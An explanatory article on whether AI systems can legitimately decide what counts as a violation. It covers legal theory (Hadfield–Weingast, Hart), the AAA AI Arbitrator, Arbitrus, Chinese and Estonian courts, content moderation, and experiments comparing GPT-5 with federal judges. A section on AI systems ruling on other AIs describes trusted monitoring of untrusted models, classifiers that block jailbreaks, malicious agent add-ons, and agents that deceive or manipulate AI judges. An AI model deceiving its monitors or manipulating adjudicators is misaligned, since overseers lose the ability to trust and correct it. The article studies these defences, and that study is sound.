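# Whether AI systems can legitimately decide what counts as wrongdoing

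## What does it mean to decide authoritatively that something is wrong?

Every community has some way of settling whether a member has broken one of its rules. Courts convict or acquit, arbitrators find breaches of contract, referees call fouls, and website moderators decide which posts break the terms of use. AI systems already help with much of this work. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from text. It can read a case file and write a ruling with reasons, so it could in principle do all of this work. An AI adjudicator is an AI system whose output determines, in law or in practice, whether a violation occurred. Lawyers, philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether any AI system could legitimately have that role.

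Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether an AI system decides well with whether it has the standing to decide. A retired judge may know the law better than the judge hearing a case, but her opinion of the case binds nobody. Meanwhile, plenty of mediocre judges hold office, and people obey their rulings. The standing to judge is less obvious than it looks because it consists mostly of how other people behave.

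### Why a group needs one source of verdicts

In 2012, Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, published a model of legal order without police or a state, in which people deal with one another and can refuse to. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) adapted the model for AI agents and summarised its two parts. A classification institution labels all behaviour as punishable or not punishable, and an enforcement mechanism gives people a reason to avoid punishable behaviour.

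The model starts from the people who punish. For most of human history, ordinary members of a group have done the punishing themselves, by criticising, mocking, refusing to trade or shutting someone out, and they still do much of it. When the punisher was not the victim, social scientists call this third-party punishment. It is puzzling because the punisher gives something up and gets no direct benefit.

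Hadfield and Weingast work through the puzzle with two buyers and a seller. To illustrate with invented numbers, each buyer pays 10 for a delivery that is worth 15 to her and costs the seller 6 to supply properly. The seller occasionally has a chance to skimp on one buyer's delivery, which saves him the 6 and leaves her with something worthless. If only she stays away the next time, he loses his margin of 4 on one sale, so skimping is still profitable. If both buyers stay away, he loses 8, which is more than he saved. Deterring him therefore requires the buyer who received a good delivery to give up a purchase because the other buyer's delivery was bad.

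A buyer joins a boycott over the other buyer's bad delivery only to protect her own future deliveries, since the model gives her no sense of justice and no affection for the other buyer. If an undeterred seller would cheat her one time in five, a purchase is worth 2 to her on average (four-fifths of 15, minus the price of 10), so she gives up 2 by boycotting for one round. If the boycott keeps the seller honest, her average gain rises from 2 to 5 in every later round. But the threat of a boycott works only if she acts on it. If she buys as usual after the other buyer's bad delivery, the seller and the other buyer both conclude that she no longer backs the scheme, nobody expects a joint boycott again, and the seller goes back to skimping.

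That deals with the buyers' willingness to boycott, but they must also boycott over the same acts. Each has her own idea of a bad delivery, which the other cannot inspect. A two-day delay that ruins a buyer with no stock barely affects one with a full warehouse. If each punished by her own standard, joint boycotts would happen only by chance, and the seller could not tell which acts to avoid. So they need one classification, and each has to know that the others are using it. It need not match either buyer's view exactly. In the example, a classification that agreed with the second buyer only half the time would still gain her 1.5 in each later round, enough to recover the cost of a boycott within two rounds, though one that almost never agreed with her would not be worth defending.

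Sarkar and colleagues describe this as a problem of selection. Many punishment schemes could keep people cooperating in a long-running relationship, and the group has to settle on one. Once it has, a member gains nothing by punishing according to her own list of wrongs, since everyone else uses the shared one.

Small groups often manage without an official source on what counts as wrong. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) describes implicit norms that nobody can state precisely, such as how close to stand to someone during a conversation. People still agree on when somebody has stood too close.

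Growth makes this harder. In *Interview with Gillian Hadfield* (Patel, 2025), Hadfield describes a group that disapproves of people who sit under a tree while others work. One of its bow makers then stops making bows and spends his time supervising apprentices. The group has no custom for deciding whether he is idle or has invented a job, because the case has never come up, and members who disagree about it will punish differently. At some point the group needs an identifiable body that can give one answer for everybody. Hadfield's examples of such bodies include elders, chieftains, councils, kings, parliaments and juries, and recent proposals would add new bodies to classify conduct for AI agents. In the model, people will keep taking part in punishment only if the body's classifications are stable, general and clear, it is neutral between the parties, and its reasoning is impersonal, so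 that the label does not depend on who applies it.

### Classification and enforcement

Researchers in this tradition write the classification as a function, C: S × A → {0, 1}, where S is the set of situations people can be in and A is the set of acts open to them. The function takes an act and the situation in which somebody did it, and returns one of two labels, say 1 for a violation and 0 for no violation. The situation matters as much as the act because whether taking a coat from a hook is theft, for example, depends on whose coat it is.

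C does not determine what happens to the violator. That is a matter of enforcement, the losses that officials or ordinary members impose because of the label. The label and the losses usually occur together in a modern state, where a court that finds wrongdoing can also order someone to act on it, but either can occur alone. Parliaments leave old offences on the books that no one has prosecuted in living memory, so those acts are still labelled wrong but go unpunished. A man who slashes his neighbour's tyres over a private grudge imposes a loss without any shared label.

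Separating the job of finding a violation from the job of enforcing the finding matters for AI because the two raise different worries. Software that freezes an account after a human moderator has found a violation is enforcing. A system that makes the finding and leaves every consequence to humans is an AI adjudicator. An adjudicator can have great influence without enforcing anything. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the classification institution has no enforcement powers, yet the whole pattern of punishment depends on its classifications.

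A ruling is authoritative when others treat it as settling the matter because of who gave it, whether or not they agree. Anybody can announce what counts as wrong, but the announcement has authority only if people follow it. In the simulated orchard that Sarkar and colleagues built for their AI agents, some institutions announced norms that the established members ignored. A newcomer had to work out from the members' behaviour which institution, if any, the group followed, since a badge or an impressive name would not have shown this.

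### Reader, predictor, decider

Suppose an online marketplace has a rule against harassing sellers. A buyer whose parcel is three weeks late writes to the seller, "I know where your shop is, and I'll be there on Saturday." He may mean to collect a refund in person or to frighten her. The seller reports the message.

An AI system could be used in this case to read and report a ruling that the marketplace's human moderators have already made. When the seller's lawyer asks for the result, the system finds the file and reports that the moderators classified the message as harassment. If it misreads the file, the ruling does not change, and anyone can correct the mistake by checking the file. A system used this way has nothing to report if the moderators have not ruled.

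A predictor estimates how the moderators will rule before they do so. It has learned from many thousands of earlier messages and the moderators' findings on them, and it might put the chance that they will find harassment in this message at 70 per cent. The accuracy of its estimates depends on how the moderators rule, not on whether the messages really are harassment. A single case can't show how accurate it is, but across all the messages it rates at 70 per cent, the moderators should find harassment in about seven out of ten. If the moderators are harsher on buyers who write clumsy English, an accurate predictor will forecast harsher rulings for those buyers.

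When the system is the decider, it applies the rule to the buyer's message and returns "harassment". That output is the ruling, and nobody waits for a human to confirm it. The marketplace suspends the buyer, and sellers who see the finding on his profile turn down his orders.

Many legal statements work this way. Kwak (2017), in *What's in a Game?*, calls them performative utterances, the philosopher J.L. Austin's term, because the law gives particular people the power to make a statement true by uttering it. For example, an official can pronounce a couple man and wife, and a legislature can proclaim a statute. A ruling on the Saturday message is only partly performative. It makes the buyer a violator for the marketplace's purposes, and no further fact could show that he lacks that status. But whoever issues the ruling is also claiming that the message was harassment, and that claim can be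 false.

The same software could fill all three roles, and which one it fills depends on what other people do with its output. Inspecting the code would not reveal the role, because a decider might work by forecasting what moderators would have said, and a predictor might make its forecast by reasoning from the text of the rule. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a similar point about courts in *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Private citizens and judges may apply the same criteria to find out what the law is, but other rules give the judges' statements a special authoritative status, as the rules of a game do for the statements of an umpire or a scorer.

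### A final ruling can still be wrong

Hart returned to the scorer in the next chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, to challenge the saying that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Sceptics took the saying to show that rules never really bind a court whose decisions are final, since no one can do anything within the system about a supreme court's mistake.

Many games have no official scorer. The players keep score themselves and mostly agree, and a player who announces the score is applying the scoring rule as best he can. Suppose the players then bring in a scorer and add a rule that makes his count final. What the players think about the score no longer affects the result, and in this sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. Hart imagines a scorer who is honestly mistaken, drunk or abusing his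 position, and who records a run when the batsman never moved. That run counts even though recording it was a mistake.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer in that game cannot be wrong, and a player who announces the score can only be predicting what the scorer will say. A player who announces the score in cricket or baseball is applying the scoring rule, though without official standing. If the scorer contradicts him, it would be absurd to say that his prediction had failed, because he wasn't making one. A buyer who protests "that message was not harassment" is also applying a rule without official standing, and so is an LLM when somebody idly asks for its opinion of the message.

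The scorer's rulings are, in Hart's phrase, "though final, not infallible". The same is true of an AI adjudicator's rulings. An operator who answers complaints with "the system found harassment, so it was harassment" is treating a final ruling as if it had to be correct. The possibility that an error will go uncorrected doesn't distinguish an AI from a supreme court or any other final authority. A marketplace can add more levels of appeal, but the last decision-maker can still err. How often an AI errs, and in which cases, is still a serious question.

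One objection to Hart is that his distinction seems to make the law contradict itself. An official who carries out a final but legally mistaken ruling does what the law requires, yet he does something that the law, correctly applied, did not call for. It would then sometimes be legally correct to do what is legally incorrect. The most natural reply is that the two requirements apply to different people. The scorer must count according to the scoring rule, and everyone else must accept his count under the rule about finality. If he credits a run that was never scored, he breaks the scoring rule, but players who accept his count are still following the rule about finality. This may not remove the strangeness, but many human institutions work this way.

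Hart allows that a game survives the occasional absurd ruling by its scorer. But if absurd rulings become frequent, or the scorer stops caring about the scoring rule, then either the players no longer accept the scorer's rulings or they have begun, perhaps without noticing, to play "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says. Hart doesn't specify how many absurd rulings are too many, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

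Rules also have what Hart calls open texture, which matters more for law than for cricket. They have a core of plain cases and a border where the wording doesn't settle the answer. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but the word "vehicle" doesn't settle whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car, so whoever decides has to make a choice. The same is true of the marketplace's rule. "I will burn your shop down" is harassment on anybody's reading, while the Saturday message lies somewhere near the border. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* observes that Hart never denied that judges have discretion in such cases, and claimed only that this doesn't turn adjudication into scorer's discretion. Adjudication remains different because the rule settles the core cases.

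Hart traced open texture to two handicaps of human rule-makers. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want in the cases they did not foresee. A machine might help with the first handicap, but it is much less clear that it could help with the second. If the marketplace has never settled how much unease its sellers should put up with so that angry buyers can speak plainly, there is no decision for a system to discover, however much it has read. The system can still estimate how the moderators would rule, but if it decides the case itself, it also settles a little of the marketplace's policy.

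### How a forecast becomes a ruling

An AI system can become a decider even if nobody appoints it and its software doesn't change.

Suppose the marketplace receives 10,000 reports a month and its moderators rule on every one. It buys a predictor that agrees with them 95 per cent of the time and, to save time, shows the forecasts to the parties and the staff. Nobody has given the system any authority, but a seller who learns that her report has a 10 per cent chance of success drops it. A buyer with a 90 per cent chance of losing apologises and accepts the suspension. The moderators, who have a backlog, approve the confident forecasts with little thought and concentrate on the doubtful ones. After a year, they may be thinking through perhaps 300 reports a month.

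Those 300 are an unrepresentative sample, because they are the cases where the forecast was uncertain or somebody was unusually stubborn. The other 9,700 have no independent ruling to compare with the forecast. The figure of 95 in 100 describes a period that has ended. If engineers now retrain the system on the past year's outcomes, they will be training it largely on its own forecasts, and its measured agreement with the record may well rise. Even the 300 are a weaker check if the moderators see the forecast before they rule and lean towards it.

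Meanwhile, the sellers have started to turn buyers away based on the forecast. Each seller has a reason to follow it because the others do, and a seller who relies on her own idea of harassment punishes alone. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the forecast has become the group's shared classification, and the system that issues it has become authoritative in the same way a council of elders would.

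Hart described courts gaining powers in a similar way. Before the English case *Rex v. Taylor*, it was an open question whether the Court of Criminal Appeal could depart from its own precedents in matters of personal liberty. The court ruled that it could, and the ruling was accepted. "Here power acquires authority ex post facto from success," Hart wrote. The judges and everyone who read the judgment at least knew that the court was claiming a new power, whereas no one in the marketplace claimed one.

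Forecasting what courts will decide does not always displace their decisions. Lawyers have done it for centuries, and clients have settled cases based on their forecasts, yet courts have continued to decide cases. One likely reason is that the two sides consult different lawyers, and some cases go to trial because those lawyers disagree. When both sides get the same forecast from the same system, fewer cases go to trial. Hart offers a deeper reason. A good forecast of a court's decision generally depends on knowing that its judges treat the rules as standards to follow, much as we can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally because we know the player follows the rules of chess. Forecasters therefore rely on courts' practice of applying the rules, and they have little to rely on when that practice shrinks to a few hundred unusual cases.

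What counts as an error also changes once the moderators have mostly stopped ruling. While they are still ruling, the system is wrong when it fails to match their decisions. Afterwards, it can be wrong only as a scorer can, by misapplying the rule against harassment, and the mistake will be noticed only if there are people who can still apply the rule themselves and bother to do so. If there are none, the marketplace is close to playing scorer's discretion. To guard against that, it could draw 200 reports at random each month and ask moderators to rule on them without seeing the forecast. This would take little work and is probably worth doing. The system would still decide the other 9,800 cases, but people could find out how well it was deciding them.

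There is no clear moment when a system stops predicting and starts deciding, and the product's label is a poor guide. A more useful test is whether someone who thinks the output is wrong can, without unmanageable effort or expense, get a person to review the message afresh and have that person's judgment replace the system's prediction. If she can't do this in practice, the system is deciding rather than predicting.

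### Legitimacy and acceptance

None of this shows whether the system ought to have the power it has gained. Hadfield says her theory describes how normative order holds together and does not start from a moral premise. She told Patel that an AI that came closer to the correct answer would not be enough for stability, because a normative order depends on its members' voluntary decisions, and most of them have to look at the answer and think it fair. This is a claim about what people will accept, and the model allows for orders that are stable but unjust. If there is a third buyer whose boycott nobody needs, the other two can sustain a classification under which cheating her is not a violation.

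Someone's power over others is legitimate if it is morally permissible for them to hold it. A decision-maker can lack legitimacy even if everyone obeys. Philosophers disagree about whether legitimacy comes from consent, good results, fair procedure or something else.

Acceptance, which social scientists also call descriptive legitimacy, means that people believe a decision-maker is entitled to decide and are willing to comply. Researchers can measure it with surveys or experiments. People may accept a decision-maker because it deserves acceptance, because they have long been used to it, or because it has deceived them.

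## Where do AI systems already decide what counts as a violation?

Few institutions say that an AI system decides their cases. Many more use a system to produce a draft, a forecast or a flag, and leave the decision, at least officially, to a person. How close such a system comes to deciding cases itself depends on who can overturn its output and how often they do. Institutions usually publish who can overturn it but hardly ever how often that happens, so judging a system's role involves some guesswork.

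### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to going to court. Two parties agree, usually in a clause of their contract, that an arbitrator will settle any dispute between them. Courts will enforce the arbitrator's decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association runs such proceedings and had 580,000 new cases in 2025.

The American Arbitration Association launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first AI arbitrator that a major arbitral institution would use to decide outcomes. According to the launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it was available only for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. For example, a roofer who wants his last invoice paid and a builder who says the roof leaks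 could use it if the contract, emails and photographs are enough to show who is right.

The American Arbitration Association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards, the law firm Akin Gump reported in *International Arbitration* (2026). It then tested the system on completed cases. The standard was "human parity" rather than perfection, according to the association's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026). Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that if past awards consistently favoured certain contract clauses or industry practices, the system's drafts may favour them too. Outsiders would struggle to check this because awards are often confidential.

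Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has ten business days to agree. If she refuses, the claimant gets a refund. If the parties had already agreed to bring the dispute to the association, it then goes to ordinary arbitration.

If she agrees, each side submits its arguments and evidence, and the system summarises them. The parties can correct the summaries of their own claims and comment on the system's account of the case as a whole. Meanwhile, the system picks the human arbitrator who will check its work, though only from a roster that the association controls. If a party objects to that arbitrator on grounds such as bias, the system picks another.

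According to the American Arbitration Association's current *AI Arbitrator* page, a human arbitrator edits the system's list of key issues and then gives feedback on its analysis of each one before the system drafts an award with brief reasons. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, then signs it and issues it as the award.

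After that, the parties can ask the arbitrator to fix clerical, typographical and calculation errors, but not to reconsider the decision. American courts set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, and an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law is not normally enough. So in practice, only the arbitrator can correct a draft that is wrong on the merits. The parties can limit the consequences of a mistake by agreeing at the outset that the award will be advisory.

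Under the association's rules, the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews and finalises. On its website, the association tells prospective users that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own" and mainly provides analysis and summaries. These statements are compatible, but they give different impressions of who decides the case. The AI's unsigned draft covers everything an award would, including damages and costs.

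How much the signature adds depends on how often arbitrators change the result. Another law firm, Travers Smith, observed that parties would want to know how often human review confirms or overturns the system's decisions, but the association does not appear to have published a figure. The system would look much more like the decider, and less like a fallible assistant, if arbitrators signed 99 in 100 drafts unchanged than if they reversed a third, although they might also sign that many because the drafts were good and they had checked them properly. Gorer is concerned that arbitrators will come to review the machine's output instead of judging the case for themselves.

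There may be very few awards to study so far. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the AAA's AI Arbitrator had not issued one by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, reported that many lawyers liked the idea but were reluctant to go first. Their reluctance is understandable, since a lawyer who loses before the AI Arbitrator has to explain to the client why they used it. Later in 2026, the AAA opened the system to documents-only commercial disputes between two parties. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reported that the AAA expects to move eventually into consumer and employment cases. In those cases, one side usually writes the arbitration clause, and the other side may not have read it.

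The slow start also affects how to interpret the association's advertised savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. Its website attributes similar numbers to "early results", but the American Arbitration Association's leaflet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) had already attributed savings of at least 35 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time to "early testing". The figures therefore began as estimates from trials, not as a record of real disputes.

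The association has also projected that a case that would normally take 60 to 75 days will take 30 to 45. That is a saving of 40 to 50 per cent, about twice the advertised one. But the rules allow a case to take longer than either figure suggests. The respondent has ten business days to agree, each of the three main rounds of submissions can take another ten, and the award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. That adds up to 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for comments. The association must be assuming that parties file early or that the count starts later.

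The Resolution Simulator, a companion product to the AI Arbitrator, takes one party's account of a dispute and returns a simulated decision that binds nobody. Quinn Emanuel describe it as using the same analytical reasoning as the AI Arbitrator. In *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, the association warns users not to confuse the two, and they do differ, since the simulator predicts a decision but issues no award. But the association offers it partly for settlement preparation, so its forecasts may end some disputes before an arbitrator sees them, as the marketplace's forecasts did.

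### Arbitration with no human arbitrator

Arbitrus, an American service, was designed to work without a human arbitrator. Fortuna Arbitration planned to launch it for private disputes on 3 February 2025, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs* (2025). The company promised to halve the cost of arbitration, though its founders have elsewhere claimed a reduction from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

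The founders described how the system finds law in an interview, Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*. It first works out which jurisdiction's law is relevant. It then searches for cases by turning each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what the text is about, and comparing vectors by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

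The result is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means that the texts discuss similar things. The system ranks past cases by this score, and several AI models then check the sources it has retrieved. The method is good at finding cases that resemble the dispute, but it doesn't show that a case is still good law or that the resemblance matters legally, so the system relies heavily on the later checks.

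The developers tested Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported that it invented no sources and addressed every issue. The lack of invented sources matters because made-up citations have embarrassed many lawyers who used LLMs. But a ruling can cite real cases, address every issue and still favour the wrong party. Hypothetical disputes also tend to have settled facts, whereas real parties disagree about what happened. The founders told Law360 that if Arbitrus and human arbitrators decided the same 100 cases, Arbitrus would get a much higher percentage right under existing law, but counting invented sources and missed issues can't establish that.

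Because no arbitrator revises the ruling, the first human who can reject it is probably a judge. If the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce the award, and the court may have to decide whether a ruling by software is an award at all. No judge reviews the ruling if the loser simply pays. Judges have started to face related questions about human arbitrators who rely on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside one award for overreliance on AI.

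Arbitrus is therefore designed to decide disputes, but it is hard to tell how many it has decided because there seems to be no public count of its awards. According to Bob Ambrogi (2025), the legal journalist who reported on the planned launch, Arbitrus's developers foresee an "Arbitration State" in which private automated systems handle a growing share of legal conflicts, and they have introduced the product to institutions in Latin America, including the Lima bar association.

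### Chinese and Estonian courts

Press reports often describe China and Estonia as already having AI judges. In *What Happens When “Your Honor” Is a Robot?*, Mystal (2026) repeats the usual claims. He writes that the Chinese government says AI adjudicates millions of cases a year, that litigants accept 98 per cent of the rulings without appeal, and that Estonia uses AI judges for small claims.

The claim about China conflicts with a December 2022 opinion on the use of AI in the judicial system, issued by the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court. The opinion prohibits AI from replacing judges in deciding cases, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use a system's output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. Parties and judges may stop using an AI tool at any point.

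The impressive numbers appear to come from reports from around 2019 about China's internet courts. These courts handle filing, evidence and hearings online, and human judges decide the cases. Mystal's figures of 40 days for a case and 37 minutes for a hearing in Beijing make sense as a description of online litigation. The animated judge in many of the stories guided litigants through procedure. A low appeal rate for small online disputes in such a court is very little evidence about whether people accept verdicts from a machine.

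Chinese courts do automate a lot of the work around the verdict. Software transcribes hearings, finds similar cases and drafts documents, and a court in Shenzhen introduced an LLM in 2024 to help judges throughout a trial. Some courts also use systems that compare a judge's proposed ruling with those in similar cases and issue a warning if it is unusual. This reverses the arrangement at the American Arbitration Association, where a person checks the software's work. The judge can still go ahead, but if a warning means explaining herself to a superior, she has a reason to keep her rulings close to those in similar cases. The 2022 opinion settles who officially decides, but not how often judges with heavy caseloads depart from a draft or ignore a warning.

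Estonia seems never to have had a robot judge. In 2019, *Wired* reported that the Justice Ministry wanted an AI judge for contract disputes worth less than €7,000, and other outlets soon wrote as if the country had one. The ministry said in 2022 that it was not developing an AI judge to replace human judges and had never had such a project. It was looking for ways to automate procedural steps and reduce the courts' workload. Estonia does have an electronic procedure for undisputed debts, and a debtor can take a claim out of it by objecting. Automating such a procedure would raise fewer difficulties than a robot judge, because there is no disagreement to settle.

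### Content moderation

Online platforms have gone much further than courts in letting automated systems decide what counts as a violation. A large platform has to classify far more posts than people could read, and automated systems have removed content without prior human review for years. TikTok said in 2025 that automation identified and took down more than 85 per cent of the content it removed for breaking its rules, which means the system decided those cases unless somebody complained.

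Older moderation systems learned from thousands of posts that people had labelled. If the platform changed its policy on, say, threats, staff had to label new examples and retrain the system. With an LLM, the operator can put the written policy and the post into the same prompt. For the buyer who wrote that he would be at the seller's shop on Saturday, the marketplace would supply its harassment rule, the message and perhaps the earlier correspondence. The model would return a label, such as "violation", and a rationale, perhaps that the buyer mentioned the shop's location in an angry message without saying why he was coming. The marketplace would change the standard by editing the rule.

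In 2023, OpenAI described a way to use GPT-4 for content moderation. Policy experts write a rule and label a small set of examples, and the model labels the same examples without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt the model to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the rule and rewrite it. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the results. The procedure can expose vague wording that human moderators had been interpreting out of habit. The experts may also end up writing the rule to suit the model that will apply it.

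In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of models that anyone can download and use with their own policy. The company acknowledged that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better, and that running a reasoning model on every post takes a lot of time and computing power. OpenAI itself uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content for the slower model to check, so the slower model never assesses a harmful post that the classifiers miss.

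Platforms can also use LLMs to prevent wrongful removals. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said in January 2025 that it had begun using them to give a second opinion on some content before taking action. When an LLM prevents a removal this way, it is disagreeing with another automated system.

The European Union's Digital Services Act generally requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to give the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms above a certain size must also send these statements to a public database, which makes some automated moderation visible. Each entry records whether the platform used automated means to detect the content and, separately, whether the decision was fully, partly or not automated. This roughly matches the distinction between flagging a post and ruling on it. The overall share of automated decisions in the database is a poor measure of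 how AI polices speech, though, because platforms report their own data and a huge number of entries have come from Google Shopping, where the typical decision concerns a product listing.

The Act permits a machine to make the first ruling, but users can complain to the platform. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make solely by automated means. Users who don't complain, because they are busy or didn't notice the removal, are left with the machine's ruling.

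### AI systems that rule on other AI systems

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, now deal with one another as well as with people. They act too fast for a human to judge each step, which creates a demand for judgments that only another machine could make in time.

AI developers already have systems that decide, on a small scale, what counts as a violation. In 2023, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested a system in which a weaker but trusted model scored code from a stronger, untrusted model by how suspicious it looked. People would then inspect the most suspicious pieces and decide whether anything was wrong. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which the company described in 2025, go further. They check a chatbot's reply, as it appears, against a written list of permitted and forbidden content. If they find a violation, they stop the reply without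 a person confirming the finding. In Anthropic's automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

Those monitors belong to a company that controls the model they watch. Agents on the open internet have no common owner. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) asks what institutions they would need. The case study is OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own autonomous agents, and the services that have grown up around it. One of these is Moltbook, a social network with more than 770,000 registered agents, about 12 per cent of them active in the period that researchers studied. Drawing on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, Ruan lists sixteen kinds of institution that a lasting society of agents should have, including a judicial body that interprets the rules.

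Ruan then divides the sixteen into 64 functions and looks for public evidence of each. OpenClaw and its surrounding services covered at most 19 per cent of them, mostly through technical infrastructure, with almost no active governance. The number depends heavily on Parsons's scheme, and another sociologist would have drawn up a different list. But somebody does need to classify conduct. In one attack, 1,184 malicious add-ons appeared among the "skills" that OpenClaw agents can install. The operator of a registry has to decide which skills count as malicious before it can remove them.

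GenLayer, a blockchain project, has proposed a system that works somewhat like a court for disputes that ordinary software can't settle, such as whether a piece of work met the terms of a contract. Its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, each run an LLM and vote on the outcome. A party who rejects the result can put up money to appeal, and a larger group of validators then votes on the case, so a dispute can go through every stage without a human deciding it.

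The value of extra votes depends on whether the models make independent mistakes. If five models are each wrong one time in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will be wrong less than one time in a hundred. Models trained on much the same text are unlikely to be that independent, and wording that an agent uses to fool one of them may well fool the rest. Ruan concedes that deceptive agents will treat governance institutions as obstacles to get round, and argues that designers should plan for this from the start. For an AI court, that would mean assuming that some parties write their submissions to manipulate the judge.

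## Do AI systems apply rules as reliably as human judges?

The American Arbitration Association tested its AI Arbitrator against "human parity", a standard that depends on how reliably humans apply rules. Researchers have measured this by giving many judges the same invented case, so that differences between rulings can't come from differences between cases. The judges followed the law less often than most lawyers would probably expect, and some AI systems followed it perfectly. AI systems have done much worse in tests that didn't supply the relevant law or specify which question to answer.

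### A car accident and two possible laws

In 2017 and 2018, the law professors Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann gave 61 US federal judges a file on an invented car accident. A woman had been severely injured in a car that her friend was driving, and a court had already valued her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped this kind of damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so she would receive $500,000 less under Kansas law.

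Klerman and Spamann varied three features of the case, each with two options, to make eight versions (a 2×2×2 design). The first was whether the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, a looser test that calls for more judgment, under which courts apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the accident and the parties. The second was whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, with both parties living in the other state. The third was whether Parker or Rodgers was the more sympathetic party, based on details in the file such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

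In one version, the case is in South Dakota, the accident and injury happened in Nebraska, both parties lived in Kansas at the time, and Parker is the sympathetic one. The South Dakota precedents in the file favoured the state where both parties lived when the accident happened, so Kansas law applies and Parker gets $250,000. Rodgers later moved to South Dakota, so a careless judge might conclude that the parties had no home state in common. A judge who decided out of sympathy would choose Nebraska law and award Parker the full $750,000.

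Only 2 of the 11 judges who received this version chose Kansas. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same file 25 times to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and it chose Kansas every time. They also ran the other seven versions 25 times each, and GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 52 per cent of cases. Which party was sympathetic did not significantly affect the decisions of GPT-5 or the judges, so the table combines those versions.

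| Court | Accident | Parties' home state | Correct law | Judges who chose it | GPT-5 runs that chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

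Overall, the judges chose Kansas law 32 per cent of the time when it was correct and 30 per cent of the time when it was not, so the law seems to have made hardly any difference to their choices. It may have mattered in Wyoming, where 10 of 13 judges followed the rule, but 13 judges are too few to show much.

GPT-5's perfect score is also limited evidence, because the 200 runs are one model's answers to eight versions of one case. That is more like questioning one judge repeatedly than polling 200 judges, and it can't show how GPT-5 would handle a burglary or a breach of contract. The judges, meanwhile, had no clerks or colleagues to consult and much less time than usual.

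Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 might have read the original study during training. It couldn't identify the file's source, and it sometimes credited the materials to Cass Sunstein, a law professor who wasn't involved. Telling the model that it was taking part in an experiment didn't change its score. Among the other models, Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92 per cent of runs, GPT-4o in 90 per cent, o4-mini in 79 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in 75 per cent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed it in 50 per cent, slightly below the judges. GPT-4.1 always followed South Dakota's standard and never Wyoming's rule, apparently because it applied the law of the parties' home state whichever court it was supposed to be sitting in.

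### A war-crimes appeal

Before the car accident experiment, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Lars Klöhn had tested on 31 US federal judges and later on 91 law students. A military leader had been convicted of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supplied. The appeal turned on whether prosecutors had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Participants received either a precedent that required this proof, which favoured reversing the conviction, or one that did not. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation after the war or a Serb who had mocked the tribunal.

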